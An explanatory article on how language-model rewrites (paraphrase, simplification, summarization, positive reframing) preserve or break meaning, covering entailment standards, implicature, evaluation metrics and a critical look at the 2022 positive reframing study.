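# Meaning preservation in text rewritten by language models, and the errors that break it

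## Rewriting tasks and the basic terms

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rewrite text on request. A user supplies a text (the source) and asks for a simpler, shorter, politer or more cheerful version (the rewrite). The user usually expects the rewrite to keep the source's meaning (meaning preservation), but models fail to do this in several recognisable ways.

Suppose someone writes "I failed my driving test on Tuesday because I still can't parallel park" and asks for a more positive version. A reasonable rewrite would be "I didn't pass my driving test on Tuesday, but now I know what to practise: parallel parking." A model might instead produce one of these:

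- "I didn't pass my driving test on Tuesday because I still can't parallel park." Two words are new and the outlook is the same. This is an insubstantial edit.
- "Parallel parking is hard, but I managed it on Tuesday and passed my driving test." The rewrite cannot be true if the source is true, which makes it a premise contradiction.
- "I failed my driving test on Tuesday, and I'm proud that I have never failed one." The two halves cannot both be true. This is a self-contradiction.
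- "I failed my driving test on Tuesday, but my instructor says I'm nearly there." The source mentions no instructor. This is invented content, which researchers usually call hallucination.

The four classes come from Ziems, Li and colleagues (2022). *Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing* describes how they trained models to rewrite tweets about stress more positively and then classified the mistakes. An insubstantial edit differs from the other three errors because it preserves the meaning but doesn't do what was asked. A model that copied every internally consistent source word for word would avoid the other three errors but be useless for rewriting.

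People often use language models to rewrite text. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing was the most common use of it for work. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, users asked the model to modify, edit or translate their own text in two-thirds of writing requests.

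### What each task may change

Every rewriting task gives the model permission to change something. The tasks differ in what that is.

| Task | What may change | What should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Wording | Everything the source says |
| Simplification | Difficulty, and some detail | The essential information |
| Copyediting | Errors of grammar, spelling and punctuation | The content and most of the wording |
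| Style transfer | Tone, such as formality or politeness | Content that does not depend on the tone |
| Summarization | Length, and most of the detail | The main information |
| Positive reframing | Viewpoint | The facts and the author's underlying point |

The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the usual definition of summarization as producing a shorter version of a document that preserves its information content. A single sentence can't preserve all the information in a news article, so in practice a summarizer has to choose what to keep, and two good summaries of the same article may have little in common.

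Everyday requests are also vague about what the model may change. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) covers five common reasons for polishing academic prose with a model. "Can you fix the grammar of this text?" is a request for copyediting. A request to match the style of a particular conference gives the model much more freedom, and the experimenters added a separate instruction to keep the underlying meaning of the claim. *CLEAR* (2025) uses an even vaguer task, which is to improve the overall quality of an argument. That request does not specify what may change, and a model that shifts the tone may inadvertently change the meaning.

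A request can also set requirements beyond faithfulness to the source. Ji, Sun and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Following*, built a test from 64 such tasks. In one, the source records that a workshop has moved to Room 6 on October 14 at 14:00, along with its length, the entrance to use and the reason for the move. The model has to write a notice that contains all those facts, preferably with the new room and time at the top. A notice that omits the entrance fails a requirement of the request, while one that sends people to Room 9 misstates the source. If the notice leaves the room number until the last line, it is still accurate and complete, but worse than one that puts it at the top.

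Sentiment transfer, which turns a negative text into a positive one or the reverse, needs separate treatment because it changes the meaning on purpose. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, "this was a bland dish" becomes "this was a tasty dish". The topic and sentence structure stay the same, but the claim about the food is reversed. Ji and colleagues list sentiment with formality and politeness as something style transfer changes "while maintaining semantic consistency". That description fits politeness, but it fits sentiment only if "semantic consistency" means little more than staying on the subject. A report that a style-transfer system preserves content is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attribute the system changed.

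Researchers developed positive reframing as an alternative to this reversal. For the same dish, Ziems and colleagues suggest "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one." A reader still infers that the food disappointed, but the attention moves to the speaker's own cooking.

### How a model produces a rewrite

A language model receives the instruction and the source together as one stretch of text, the prompt. It computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, selects a token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the process with the longer text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". The example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Once it has selected "all", the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77.

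When a language model rewrites a text, it generates each new token from context that includes the source. But the source only makes some tokens more likely than others, and no step compares the finished rewrite with the source and rejects it if their meanings differ. After "I failed my driving test on Tuesday, but", a consoling remark is likely even if the source doesn't contain one. A user can ask the model to check its draft, which may help, but the model generates its verdict the same way it generated the draft.

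Training does not guarantee a faithful rewrite either. The summarizers that Maynez and colleagues examined were trained to assign a higher probability to each word in a human-written summary. A summary can score well by that measure and still be inconsistent with the article. Newer models also go through instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses. This makes a faithful rewrite more likely but not certain.

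It is tempting to blame the word-by-word procedure itself, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that human speakers produce one word at a time too. They trace errors to the fitting of a model to the distribution of language, and they prove that this leads to errors even when the training text contains none. Their argument turns the model into a yes-or-no test of whether a statement is valid: the answer is "valid" if the model gives the statement a probability above a threshold. They then show that

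error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and the misclassification rate is the share of answers on the yes-or-no test that are wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible texts, and δ measures miscalibration and is small after the first stage of training. A model that cannot distinguish valid statements from invalid ones will therefore generate invalid ones.

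The result applies most directly to facts that a model has to recall, such as a stranger's birthday. A model that rewrites text has the facts in its prompt, which should make the job easier, but it can still get them wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

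The standard terms for describing how a rewrite relates to its source come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Text A entails text B if a reader who accepts A would conclude that B is most likely true. This is looser than logical proof because the reader may use common knowledge.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected about 570,000 labelled pairs. They showed workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave these examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

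- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a pair of texts is a contradiction if the negation of the second text follows from the first, and neutral if the pair is neither an entailment nor a contradiction.

Entailment runs in one direction because the second text may contain less information than the first. Two dogs in a field are animals outdoors, but animals outdoors might be cows in a farmyard. Rewrites can therefore be checked in each direction. If the source does not entail the rewrite, the model has added or altered something, such as the encouraging driving instructor. If the rewrite does not entail the source, the model has dropped or altered something. The source should entail a good summary, but the summary should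 not entail the source, because a summary leaves out information.

Whether two sentences contradict each other depends on whether they are assumed to describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues compare "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" with "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". These contradict each other only if both are about the same boat and the same sinking; otherwise the pair is neutral. Making this assumption for every pair gives absurd results, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict a sentence about someone's lunch. The assumption is normally safe for a rewrite, which is supposed to describe the same events as the source.

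The labels are also human judgements, and annotators sometimes disagree. Bowman and colleagues obtained five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five labels matched for 98% of pairs, but all five matched for only 58%. Agreement was highest for contradiction and lowest for neutral, the label that invented content would usually get.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Agreement with the source is faithfulness. Agreement with the world is factuality. A rewrite can have either one without the other.

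The study by Maynez and colleagues gives an example of a true statement that is unfaithful to its source. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London but did not mention the year of the election. The journalist's own one-sentence summary and one model's summary both gave the year as 2016, which was correct but unsupported by the article. Another model described Sadiq Khan, the likely Labour candidate, as a former mayor of London, which was both false and unsupported by the article.

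Conversely, a paraphrase can be faithful but false. If a source gives the wrong date for a battle, a faithful paraphrase repeats it. A model that corrects the date without noting the change makes the text more accurate but departs from the source. A school textbook editor might welcome the correction, but a historian who wants a witness's account in plainer language would not.

Researchers disagree about whether a rewrite may add true information. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on this for summaries, and took the position that additions are acceptable if they are correct and improve the summary. In their own results, however, over 90% of the added material that a reader could not have inferred from the article was wrong. Those models date from 2020 or earlier, so the figure should not be applied to current ones. But a reader who has only the summary still cannot tell correct additions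 from incorrect ones.

The word "hallucination" blurs the distinction between faithfulness and factuality because researchers use it differently. Maynez and colleagues use it for any part of a summary that the document does not support, whether or not it is true. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps both senses by dividing hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types.

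The choice of definition matters for detecting the errors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares methods that use signs of a model's uncertainty to detect hallucinations. Its four test sets count different things as hallucination, from conflict with a supplied document to failure to reject a false premise. For the same model, the ranking of the methods on one test set was almost unrelated to their ranking on another (an average correlation of 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order). A low hallucination rate in answering factual questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will rewrite faithfully. In rewriting, content that the source does not support counts as hallucination even if it is true.

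### Tools for scoring rewrites

Reading thousands of rewrites is slow and expensive, so researchers also rely on automatic scores. All of them miss some changes of meaning.

The oldest automatic metrics count shared words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a rewrite also occur in a reference, usually a human-written version. ROUGE, which comes from summarization, originally measured how much of the reference appears in the rewrite. When Ziems and colleagues used BLEU and ROUGE, the references were human reframes of the same tweet, so the scores measured closeness to another person's rewrite, not to the source.

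Embedding similarity can be high even when two texts use different words. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. BERTScore compares embeddings of individual tokens, matching each token in one text with tokens in the other. These embeddings take the surrounding words into account, and "film" can get credit for matching "movie".

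An NLI classifier is a model trained on labelled pairs such as the dog captions. It takes the source as the first text and the rewrite as the second, and gives a probability for each of entailment, contradiction and neutral. Maynez and colleagues found that such entailment scores correlated more strongly with human judgements of faithfulness than ROUGE or BERTScore did.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare texts, often by a written list of criteria. Ji and colleagues had one model grade the rewrites of three others. The judge received the source, the request and the rewrite, and assessed separately whether the source supported the rewrite and whether the rewrite met the requirements. It then graded the rewrite's overall quality from 1 to 5.

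## What it means for a rewrite to keep the meaning

Researchers use at least five standards for whether a rewrite keeps the meaning, and a rewrite can pass one while failing another. The table lists them roughly from strictest to loosest. The last column gives the result under each standard when a model rewrites "this was a bland dish" as "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one."

| Standard | A rewrite passes if | The dish rewrite |
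|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment | The source entails the rewrite and the rewrite entails the source | Fails |
| One-way entailment | The source entails the rewrite | Fails |
| No contradiction | The source and the rewrite can both be true | Passes |
| Same message | A reader in the same situation would understand the same thing from either text, including what the writer only implies | Passes |
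| Same answer or action | A reader with a stated purpose would reach the same answer, or do the same thing, after reading either text | Depends on the purpose |

### Entailment in one or both directions

Mutual entailment is the logical definition of a paraphrase. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, state it exactly. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be logical formulas for the meanings of two texts, and let B be the background knowledge that all speakers of the language share. The texts are paraphrases if and only if

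(φ₁ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₂ and (φ₂ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₁

Here ∧ means "and", and X ⊨ Y means that Y is true whenever X is. If B contains the rule that anything a person paints is that person's work, then "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci". The reverse does not follow from that rule, because a person's work can be something they didn't paint, such as a symphony. The two sentences become paraphrases once B also includes the fact that the Mona Lisa is a painting.

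*Propaganda AI* (2025) still applies this definition to answers from language models. Two answers count as equivalent only if GPT-4o-mini judges that each entails the other.

In the dish example, the source does not entail the rewrite, because someone who has never cooked can find a dish bland. The rewrite does not entail the source either, because a chef can serve an excellent dish and still have made tastier ones.

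One-way entailment requires only the first half of the condition, so a rewrite may leave things out but may not add anything. The dish rewrite fails this test too, because the source does not mention the speaker's own cooking. But it could pass if entailment only requires that the second text is "most likely true", since almost everyone who cooks has made something tastier than a bland dish. The result depends on how much the reader counts as shared knowledge.

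*BALAR* (2026) uses a compromise called "non strict" equivalence. Two answers count as equivalent if neither contradicts the other and at least one entails the other. This allows additions as well as omissions. The dish rewrite doesn't contradict the original, but it still fails because neither sentence entails the other.

### No contradiction

*Finding Contradictions in Text* (De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) gives a strict and a loose definition of contradiction. Under the strict definition, two sentences contradict each other if they are not both true in any possible world. Under the loose one, they contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to both be true. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" contradict each other only in the loose sense, because each could have sold the other a boat.

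The dish rewrite passes under either definition, but so does "The waiter wore a green tie". An unrelated rewrite rarely contradicts the source, so the absence of contradiction can only be a minimum requirement.

The choice between the no-contradiction standard and one-way entailment can reverse a result. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that tones down emotionally charged text and, in one mode called COOL, also adds supplementary text. An NLI classifier labelled 27.8% of the COOL rewrites as entailment, 68.6% as neutral and 3.6% as contradiction. Over 96% of the rewrites therefore kept the meaning by the no-contradiction standard, but just over a quarter did by one-way entailment. The paper treats the low contradiction rate as evidence that the rewrites kept the meaning, but a user who wanted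 nothing added would disagree.

### Implied meaning

The dish rewrite conveys its criticism through implicature, the philosopher H. P. Grice's term for what a speaker conveys without stating it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." She hasn't said that she will miss the party, but Alan will understand that she will.

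The dish rewrite works the same way. Suppose a friend asks how dinner was and you reply, "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one". The reply is indirect, but the friend assumes that it is relevant, and it is relevant only if the comparison reflects badly on the dinner. Ziems and colleagues made this kind of implication part of the task, writing that a positive reframe "should implicate rather than contradict the source".

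Blome-Tillmann's *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)* describes two ways to cancel an implicature. In explicit cancellation, the speaker adds words that take back the implied claim, as in "I don't like parties; but I'll go to this one anyway." In contextual cancellation, the same sentence doesn't carry the implication in a different situation.

"I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one" can suggest that the dish is bland, but doesn't state it. The speaker can add "but this one is delicious" without contradiction. And if a chef says the sentence while deciding which of her best recipes to enter in a competition, nobody will conclude that the dish is bland. By contrast, "this was a bland dish, but it was full of flavour" contradicts itself, because the first clause states that the dish lacks flavour.

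This makes implicature an unreliable way to preserve meaning. The criticism is explicit in the source, but readers of the rewrite have to infer it and may lack the context to do so. Someone who sees the rewrite quoted without the friend's question might take it for a boast about the speaker's cooking. The writer is also less committed to a criticism she only implies. The Stanford entry suggests that if Barb knew she was going to the party after all, she might be guilty of misleading Alan, but not of lying. Similarly, if the restaurant complained, the writer could truthfully reply that she never called the dish bland.

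Rewriting can also remove implicatures. Many survive a change of wording. In reply to an invitation, "I don't like parties" and "I'm not into parties" both imply a refusal. Other implicatures depend on particular words. Blome-Tillmann's examples include "Marie is poor, but she's honest", which suggests that poor people are not usually honest. Replacing "but" with "and" removes that suggestion, although on Grice's account the sentence still states the same facts. A critic who writes that Frank "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely to the score" implies that Frank sang badly. A model that simplifies this to "Frank sang the song" loses the joke and the criticism.

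### Same answer or action

Sometimes a rewrite only needs to preserve what a reader does with the text. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that grade a robot's attempt to follow an instruction. It keeps a paraphrase of the instruction only if the robot's movements would receive the same grade under either wording. The paraphrase may replace "goal is" with "final state", but it may not change the target object or the required end state.

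In a similar test, reported in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators judged whether each reworded instruction set the same task as the original. Of 328 instructions, 319 passed, and none of the nine failures changed the action or the goal.

*Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (Agrawal and Carpuat, 2023) tests simplified text with reading comprehension questions. People read either an original newspaper passage or a simplified version, then answered multiple-choice questions about the original. They could mark a question as unanswerable if the passage they read did not support an answer. Even with the best supervised system, readers marked at least 14% of the questions as unanswerable.

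Whether the dish rewrite keeps the meaning depends on what the reader needs to know. A diner deciding whether to order the dish would learn the same thing from both sentences. A cook trying to improve it would not, because "bland" means the dish lacks flavour, whereas a dish that is less tasty than another could be too salty.

### What strict equivalence leaves out

Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, argue that the logical definition is much narrower than the one linguists use. They call the broader category quasi-paraphrases, meaning texts that convey approximately the same meaning in different words, and they list 25 operations that produce them. Some barely affect the meaning, such as turning "Pat loves Chris" into "Chris is loved by Pat". Mutual entailment would exclude many of the others:

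- General and specific terms: "Pat is flying in this weekend" and "Pat is flying in this Saturday"
- Approximate numbers: "at least 23" soldiers and "about 25" soldiers
- Tense: "Pat loved Chris" and "Pat loves Chris"
- Modality, which covers words such as "must" and "might": "Google must buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube"
- Likely consequences: "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube"

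Substituting one for the other in the last pair would be a serious error in a news report. Bhagat and Hovy concede that changes of tense and modality may be less accurate than other operations, but still include them. To check the list, they applied the operations to sample sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases. The annotators accepted 95% of the synonym substitutions, 80% of the changes of modality and 70% of the likely consequences. They accepted only 30% when the operation swapped a device for the person who operates it, as in "the plane took off" and "the pilot took off". Each operation had only ten test sentences, so these percentages are rough.

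Requiring mutual entailment would exclude 36% of the paraphrases in *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations* (Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch, 2019). Crowdworkers labelled 520 pairs of sentences for paraphrase and, in separate tasks, for entailment in each direction. Of the 160 pairs that counted as paraphrases, 64% had entailment in both directions, 28% in one direction only, and 8% in neither. No paraphrase was also a contradiction. Bhagat and Hovy's counts can't provide a similar figure, because synonym substitution, one of the most common operations, covers both exact and near synonyms.

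Mutual entailment would therefore exclude about a third of these paraphrases. The share might have been smaller with stricter instructions, since the workers were looking for "approximately the same meaning". Conversely, 94% of the pairs that entailed each other also counted as paraphrases.

The requirements also vary by task. Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, reviewed the research and found 25 tasks that count as paraphrasing. These tasks are purposes for rewriting, whereas Bhagat and Hovy's 25 operations are ways of changing the words. Some tasks, such as style transfer and simplification, require exactly the same meaning. Others, such as positive reframing and localization, require only a similar meaning. Localization adapts a text to a different audience. In the paper's example, a pound of rice for about a dollar becomes half a kilo for about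 one euro and 50 cents.

Even this division is hard to apply. The example of simplification turns "He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching" into "He lived in London. He was a teacher." The simpler version drops "chiefly" and "practical", so it doesn't entail the original. Gohsen and colleagues also place sentence compression among the tasks that require exactly the same meaning, but Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis note that most work on compression allows a system to discard less important information.

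These differences also appear in the corpora researchers use to train and test paraphrasing systems. Gohsen and colleagues trained a classifier to assign pairs of texts to one of five tasks, then ran it on four general-purpose paraphrase corpora. It labelled 63% of PAWS as simplification, 77% of TaPaCo as style transfer, and 62% of Wikipedia-IPC as sentence compression. Its labels for the fourth corpus were more mixed. Scores on TaPaCo and PAWS are therefore not comparable, even though both are nominally scores for paraphrasing.

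The exact percentages are doubtful. Wikipedia-IPC consists entirely of image captions, yet the classifier assigned only 16% of its pairs to the task of recaptioning images. But the classifier's errors would have to differ greatly between corpora to make four similar ones look this different.

### Hard cases

The standards give different results for some common changes. The table omits "same answer or action" because its result in every row would depend on the question.

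| Change | Example | Mutual entailment | One-way entailment | No contradiction | Same message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail dropped | "will attend the hearing on Friday" → "will attend" | Fails | Passes | Passes | Depends on the detail |
| True fact added | "The government declared victory" → "Bush declared victory" | Depends on shared knowledge | Depends on shared knowledge | Passes | Usually passes |
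| Irony made plain | "The weather's lovely" → "The weather's terrible" | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Hedge removed | "The buses might seat 40" → "The buses seat 40" | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| "And" becomes "or" | "She speaks French and Spanish" → "She speaks French or Spanish" | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Dropping a detail can change what a sentence claims. An example in Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis's survey includes the text "Mother Catherine, 82, the mother superior, will attend the hearing on Friday, he said." A person shortened it to end at "will attend". This removed the time and place, and also "he said", which turned a report of someone's claim into a plain assertion. If he was wrong, the rewrite is false even though the source is true.

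Whether replacing a specific word with a general one keeps the meaning depends on the sentence. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) treats "my chihuahua is sick" and "my dog is sick" as roughly equivalent in many settings. But "I dislike chihuahuas" should not become "I dislike dogs", because someone who dislikes chihuahuas may love every other breed.

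Whether a true addition passes either entailment standard depends on B, the shared knowledge in the formula. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis acknowledge that it may be unclear what B should include. It has to be limited to what the source's readers already know. If B included everything true, every source would entail every fact, and a model could add the height of Mount Everest to a complaint about dinner and still pass. American newspaper readers in 2003 knew who led their government, so "Bush" added no information for them. A model is trained on far more text than most of its users have read, so many of the facts it can easily add will be new to them.

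The order from strictest to loosest is only approximate, as irony shows. In the Stanford entry's example, a truck driver stuck in a blizzard tells his dispatcher that the weather is lovely. Rewriting this as "The weather is terrible" would contradict his words but convey his message. A formal rewrite such as "Conditions here are very pleasant" would pass both entailment standards, but the dispatcher might miss the irony and expect him to arrive on time.

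Whether a rewrite adds or removes a hedge affects whether the original entails it. Bhagat and Hovy accept "seat 40 students each" and "might accommodate 40 students each", said of buses, as quasi-paraphrases in either order. But the first entails the second and not the reverse, and the difference matters to a school with exactly 40 children to transport. Testing only whether the original entails the rewrite therefore detects when a model removes a hedge, but not when it adds one and makes a confident author sound unsure. Researchers have measured such shifts of certainty in models' rewrites.

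People sometimes accept a paraphrase that drops a hedge. One of Gold and colleagues' pairs was "All around the world, girls have higher chance of getting a good school education" and "Girls get a good school education everywhere." Eight in ten workers called the two sentences paraphrases, although most workers found no entailment in either direction.

Changing "she speaks French and Spanish" to "she speaks French or Spanish" passes a test of one-way entailment, because anyone who speaks both languages speaks at least one of them. But the "or" version usually implies that she doesn't speak both, or that the writer isn't sure which one she speaks. In instructions, the same change can mislead readers. An applicant who reads "send a passport or a bank statement" will send one document when the office wanted both.

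Mutual entailment catches that swap, but it can miss a change in the order of events. *Conversational Implicature*, an encyclopedia article, gives the sentence "Amanda and Beau fell in love and got married", which suggests that they fell in love first. If "and" has only its logical meaning, "Amanda and Beau got married and fell in love" is equivalent, yet most readers would think the wedding came first.

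### One general definition or one for each task

A general definition would let researchers compare results from different corpora. It would also cover the many requests in which the user doesn't explain what the text is for, and the many texts whose readers have different purposes. A strict definition also gives precise control over which text entails which. *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022) points out that approximate equivalence gives up this control in exchange for more varied wording. Someone who asks for a contract in plain English needs that control, because an added or missing condition could change what the parties owe each other.

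The best objection to a general definition is that people and models do not apply it consistently. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on pairs of sentences using three wordings of the same question. The model wrongly rejected 9% of expert examples of true paraphrases when asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases", but about 35% when asked whether they were "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content". It wrongly accepted 9% of pairs that were not paraphrases under the first wording, and under 2% with the other two. A more capable model might be more consistent, but it would still have to balance the two kinds of error, and the right balance for checking plagiarism is different from the right balance for editing contracts.

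That is an argument for defining equivalence by task. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) goes further and argues that the word "equivalent" is dangerous until someone has specified the question it relates to. It borrows the idea of Blackwell equivalence from statistics. Two observations are equivalent with respect to an unknown fact if a person who has either one could simulate the other without knowing the fact. A temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit are equivalent because anyone can convert one to the other without taking another measurement. Bhagat and Hovy take a similar but less formal view, concluding that the useful kinds of paraphrase probably depend on the application.

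This approach is limited because a stated purpose covers only part of a text. Agrawal and Carpuat say that their questions target a subset of the information, so correct answers don't show that a simplification is complete. Correct answers also don't show that the rest is accurate. One of their passages quotes a roboticist who says that an off-the-shelf drone will crash if it loses radio contact. In the simplified version, he says this about drones in general. The test question is about what happens to a "typical drone", so readers of either version can answer it correctly. But someone reading the simplified version to learn about specialized drones would find a claim that the roboticist never made.

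A workable compromise is to record the entailment label for each direction and decide by task which combinations are acceptable. A copyedited contract has to entail its source, but a summary does not. A positive reframe may be neutral in both directions, as the dish rewrite is. The labels then cannot distinguish it from an unrelated remark about the waiter's tie, so someone has to judge whether it still conveys the original complaint.

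## The 2022 positive reframing study and its four error classes

Ziems and colleagues collected 8,349 pairs of tweets and human rewrites, trained models on them, and asked people to rate the results. They sorted the best model's mistakes into the four classes. The models are long out of date, so the error percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### The tweets and the human rewrites

The source texts are tweets with the hashtag #stressed, posted between 2012 and 2021. Ziems and colleagues started with over a million and removed replies, retweets, tweets with links and tweets of under 30 characters. They also used automatic tools to filter out positive and offensive tweets. They chose the hashtag to find cognitive distortions, which are exaggerated or irrational thoughts such as "I failed this test, so I must be stupid."

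Two crowdworkers from a pool of 204 rewrote each tweet. Workers first had to pass a short test on six strategies from positive psychology, which they could then combine as they liked. The examples below come from the paper's introduction and its definitions of the strategies.

| Strategy | Share of rewrites | Source | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth mindset | 25% | "I'm such a lazy procrastinator" | "I'm determined to learn better time management" |
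| Impermanence | 19% | "I must be too stupid for school" | "everyone slips up now and then" |
| Neutralizing | 36% | "Wendy's customer service is terrible" | "Wendy's customer service could use some improvement" |
| Optimism | 49% | "I've completely worked myself to the bone this week" | "now I can kick back, relax" |
| Self-affirmation | 10% | "this was a bland dish" | "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one" |
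| Thankfulness | 13% | "wish that work could call me in early" | "I am thankful that I have a job" |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the average rewrite used about 1.5 strategies.

Some of these examples already change the meaning. In the thankfulness example, the writer doesn't want to be at home and hopes to start work early. The full rewrite expresses gratitude for a job that makes the writer want to get out of bed. But someone avoiding a family argument may dislike the job too.

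Software rejected a worker's rewrite if its Jaccard similarity to the tweet was above 90%. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The researchers also removed weak neutralizing rewrites and those that turned the writer's own thoughts into advice, such as "you should find hope".

As a further check, three annotators labelled the strategies in 100 of the rewrites. Their agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation between 0.32 and 0.68 depending on the strategy (1 would be perfect). They also rated how likely someone in the writer's situation would be to say something similar, giving an average of about 4 out of 5. They did not separately rate whether the rewrites kept the tweets' meaning.

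### The models and the three settings

Ziems and colleagues used 6,679 pairs for training, 835 for development and 835 for testing. They trained six models, of which BART and T5 did best. Both have an encoder, which processes the source, and a decoder, which generates the rewrite. Two other models, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo, received five example pairs in their prompt instead of extra training.

The study also used two baselines that generated no new text. One returned a random human rewrite from the training set. The other returned a human rewrite of the training tweet whose embedding was most similar to the source's.

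For training, the researchers joined the source s, the strategies ψ and the human rewrite t into one string g of N tokens. The model learned to maximize

(1/N) Σ log p(gᵢ | g₀, …, gᵢ₋₁)

which is the average log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. The model can therefore learn to preserve meaning only to the extent that the human rewrites do.

The study had three settings:

- **Unconstrained, p(t | s):** the model receives only the tweet.
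- **Controlled, p(t | s, ψ):** the model also receives the strategies that the human used for that tweet.
- **Predictive, p(t, ψ | s):** the model receives only the tweet, and generates both a rewrite and the strategies it used.

The controlled setting resembles an app in which the user picks a strategy. It also gives the model information about the human rewrite that the other systems lack, so its scores aren't directly comparable with theirs.

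The researchers say they split the annotations randomly into training and test data, but they don't say whether both rewrites of a tweet always went into the same set. If not, some test tweets were also in the training data, which would give the trained models an advantage over GPT-3.

### What the ratings show

Three raters scored 50 items for meaning preservation, positivity and fluency, each from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the results. BERTScore measures similarity to the human rewrites, which is why those rewrites score 100.

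| System | Meaning | Positivity | Fluency | BERTScore | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random human rewrite | 2.79 | 3.03 | 3.60 | 84.8 | 20.0 |
| Human rewrite of the most similar tweet | 3.45 | 3.97 | 4.16 | 87.6 | 17.7 |
| GPT-2 without pretraining | 3.11 | 3.66 | 3.96 | 89.6 | 16.9 |
| GPT-3 with five examples | 3.73 | 4.17 | 4.27 | 88.2 | 17.3 |
| T5, unconstrained | 4.09 | 3.79 | 4.06 | 88.7 | 35.3 |
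| BART, unconstrained | 4.13 | 3.81 | 4.15 | 89.3 | 24.4 |
| BART, controlled | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.27 | 89.6 | 24.7 |
| Human | 3.80 | 3.82 | 4.18 | 100 | 17.4 |

The controlled BART model scored 0.43 points higher than the human rewriters on meaning preservation, as expected if raters reward closeness to the source. One tweet in the paper describes an impulse to throw things, cry and scream. BART copied it, which kept its meaning intact, and added "But I'm strong, and I know I can handle it." Human rewriters took more risks with the meaning. One turned a plea for $1,000 to cover rent, bills and food into a plan to make a budget.

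The lengths fit this explanation, since BART's rewrites were about 40% longer than the human ones and T5's were about twice as long. The software also blocked near-copies from human workers but not from the models. BART's higher score for meaning therefore doesn't show that it is the better rewriter.

Random rewrites scored a surprisingly high 2.79 for meaning. For a tweet about having too much on one's mind, the random system returned a complaint that the postal service had lost a box of books. Perhaps the raters gave credit because both texts were about stress. The best model scored only 1.44 points higher than the random system, so a score near 3 doesn't show that a rewrite kept any of the meaning.

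The researchers conclude that systems such as GPT-3 "fail to preserve the meaning of the original sentence". But GPT-3 scored only 0.07 below the human rewriters, who would also fail by that standard. Some of the five human rewrites it was given to imitate were loose. One turned a complaint about the worst week ever into "I made it to the end of the most challenging week ever!", although the original tweet doesn't say the week is over.

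A difference of 0.07 is also too small to mean much with 50 items. The paper doesn't report how much the ratings varied. If the scores of individual rewrites had a standard deviation of one point, an average over 50 would have a standard error of 1/√50, or about 0.14, and the difference between two such averages would have one of about 0.2. BART's lead over the humans would be about two standard errors, and the 0.07 gap between the humans and GPT-3 about a third of one.

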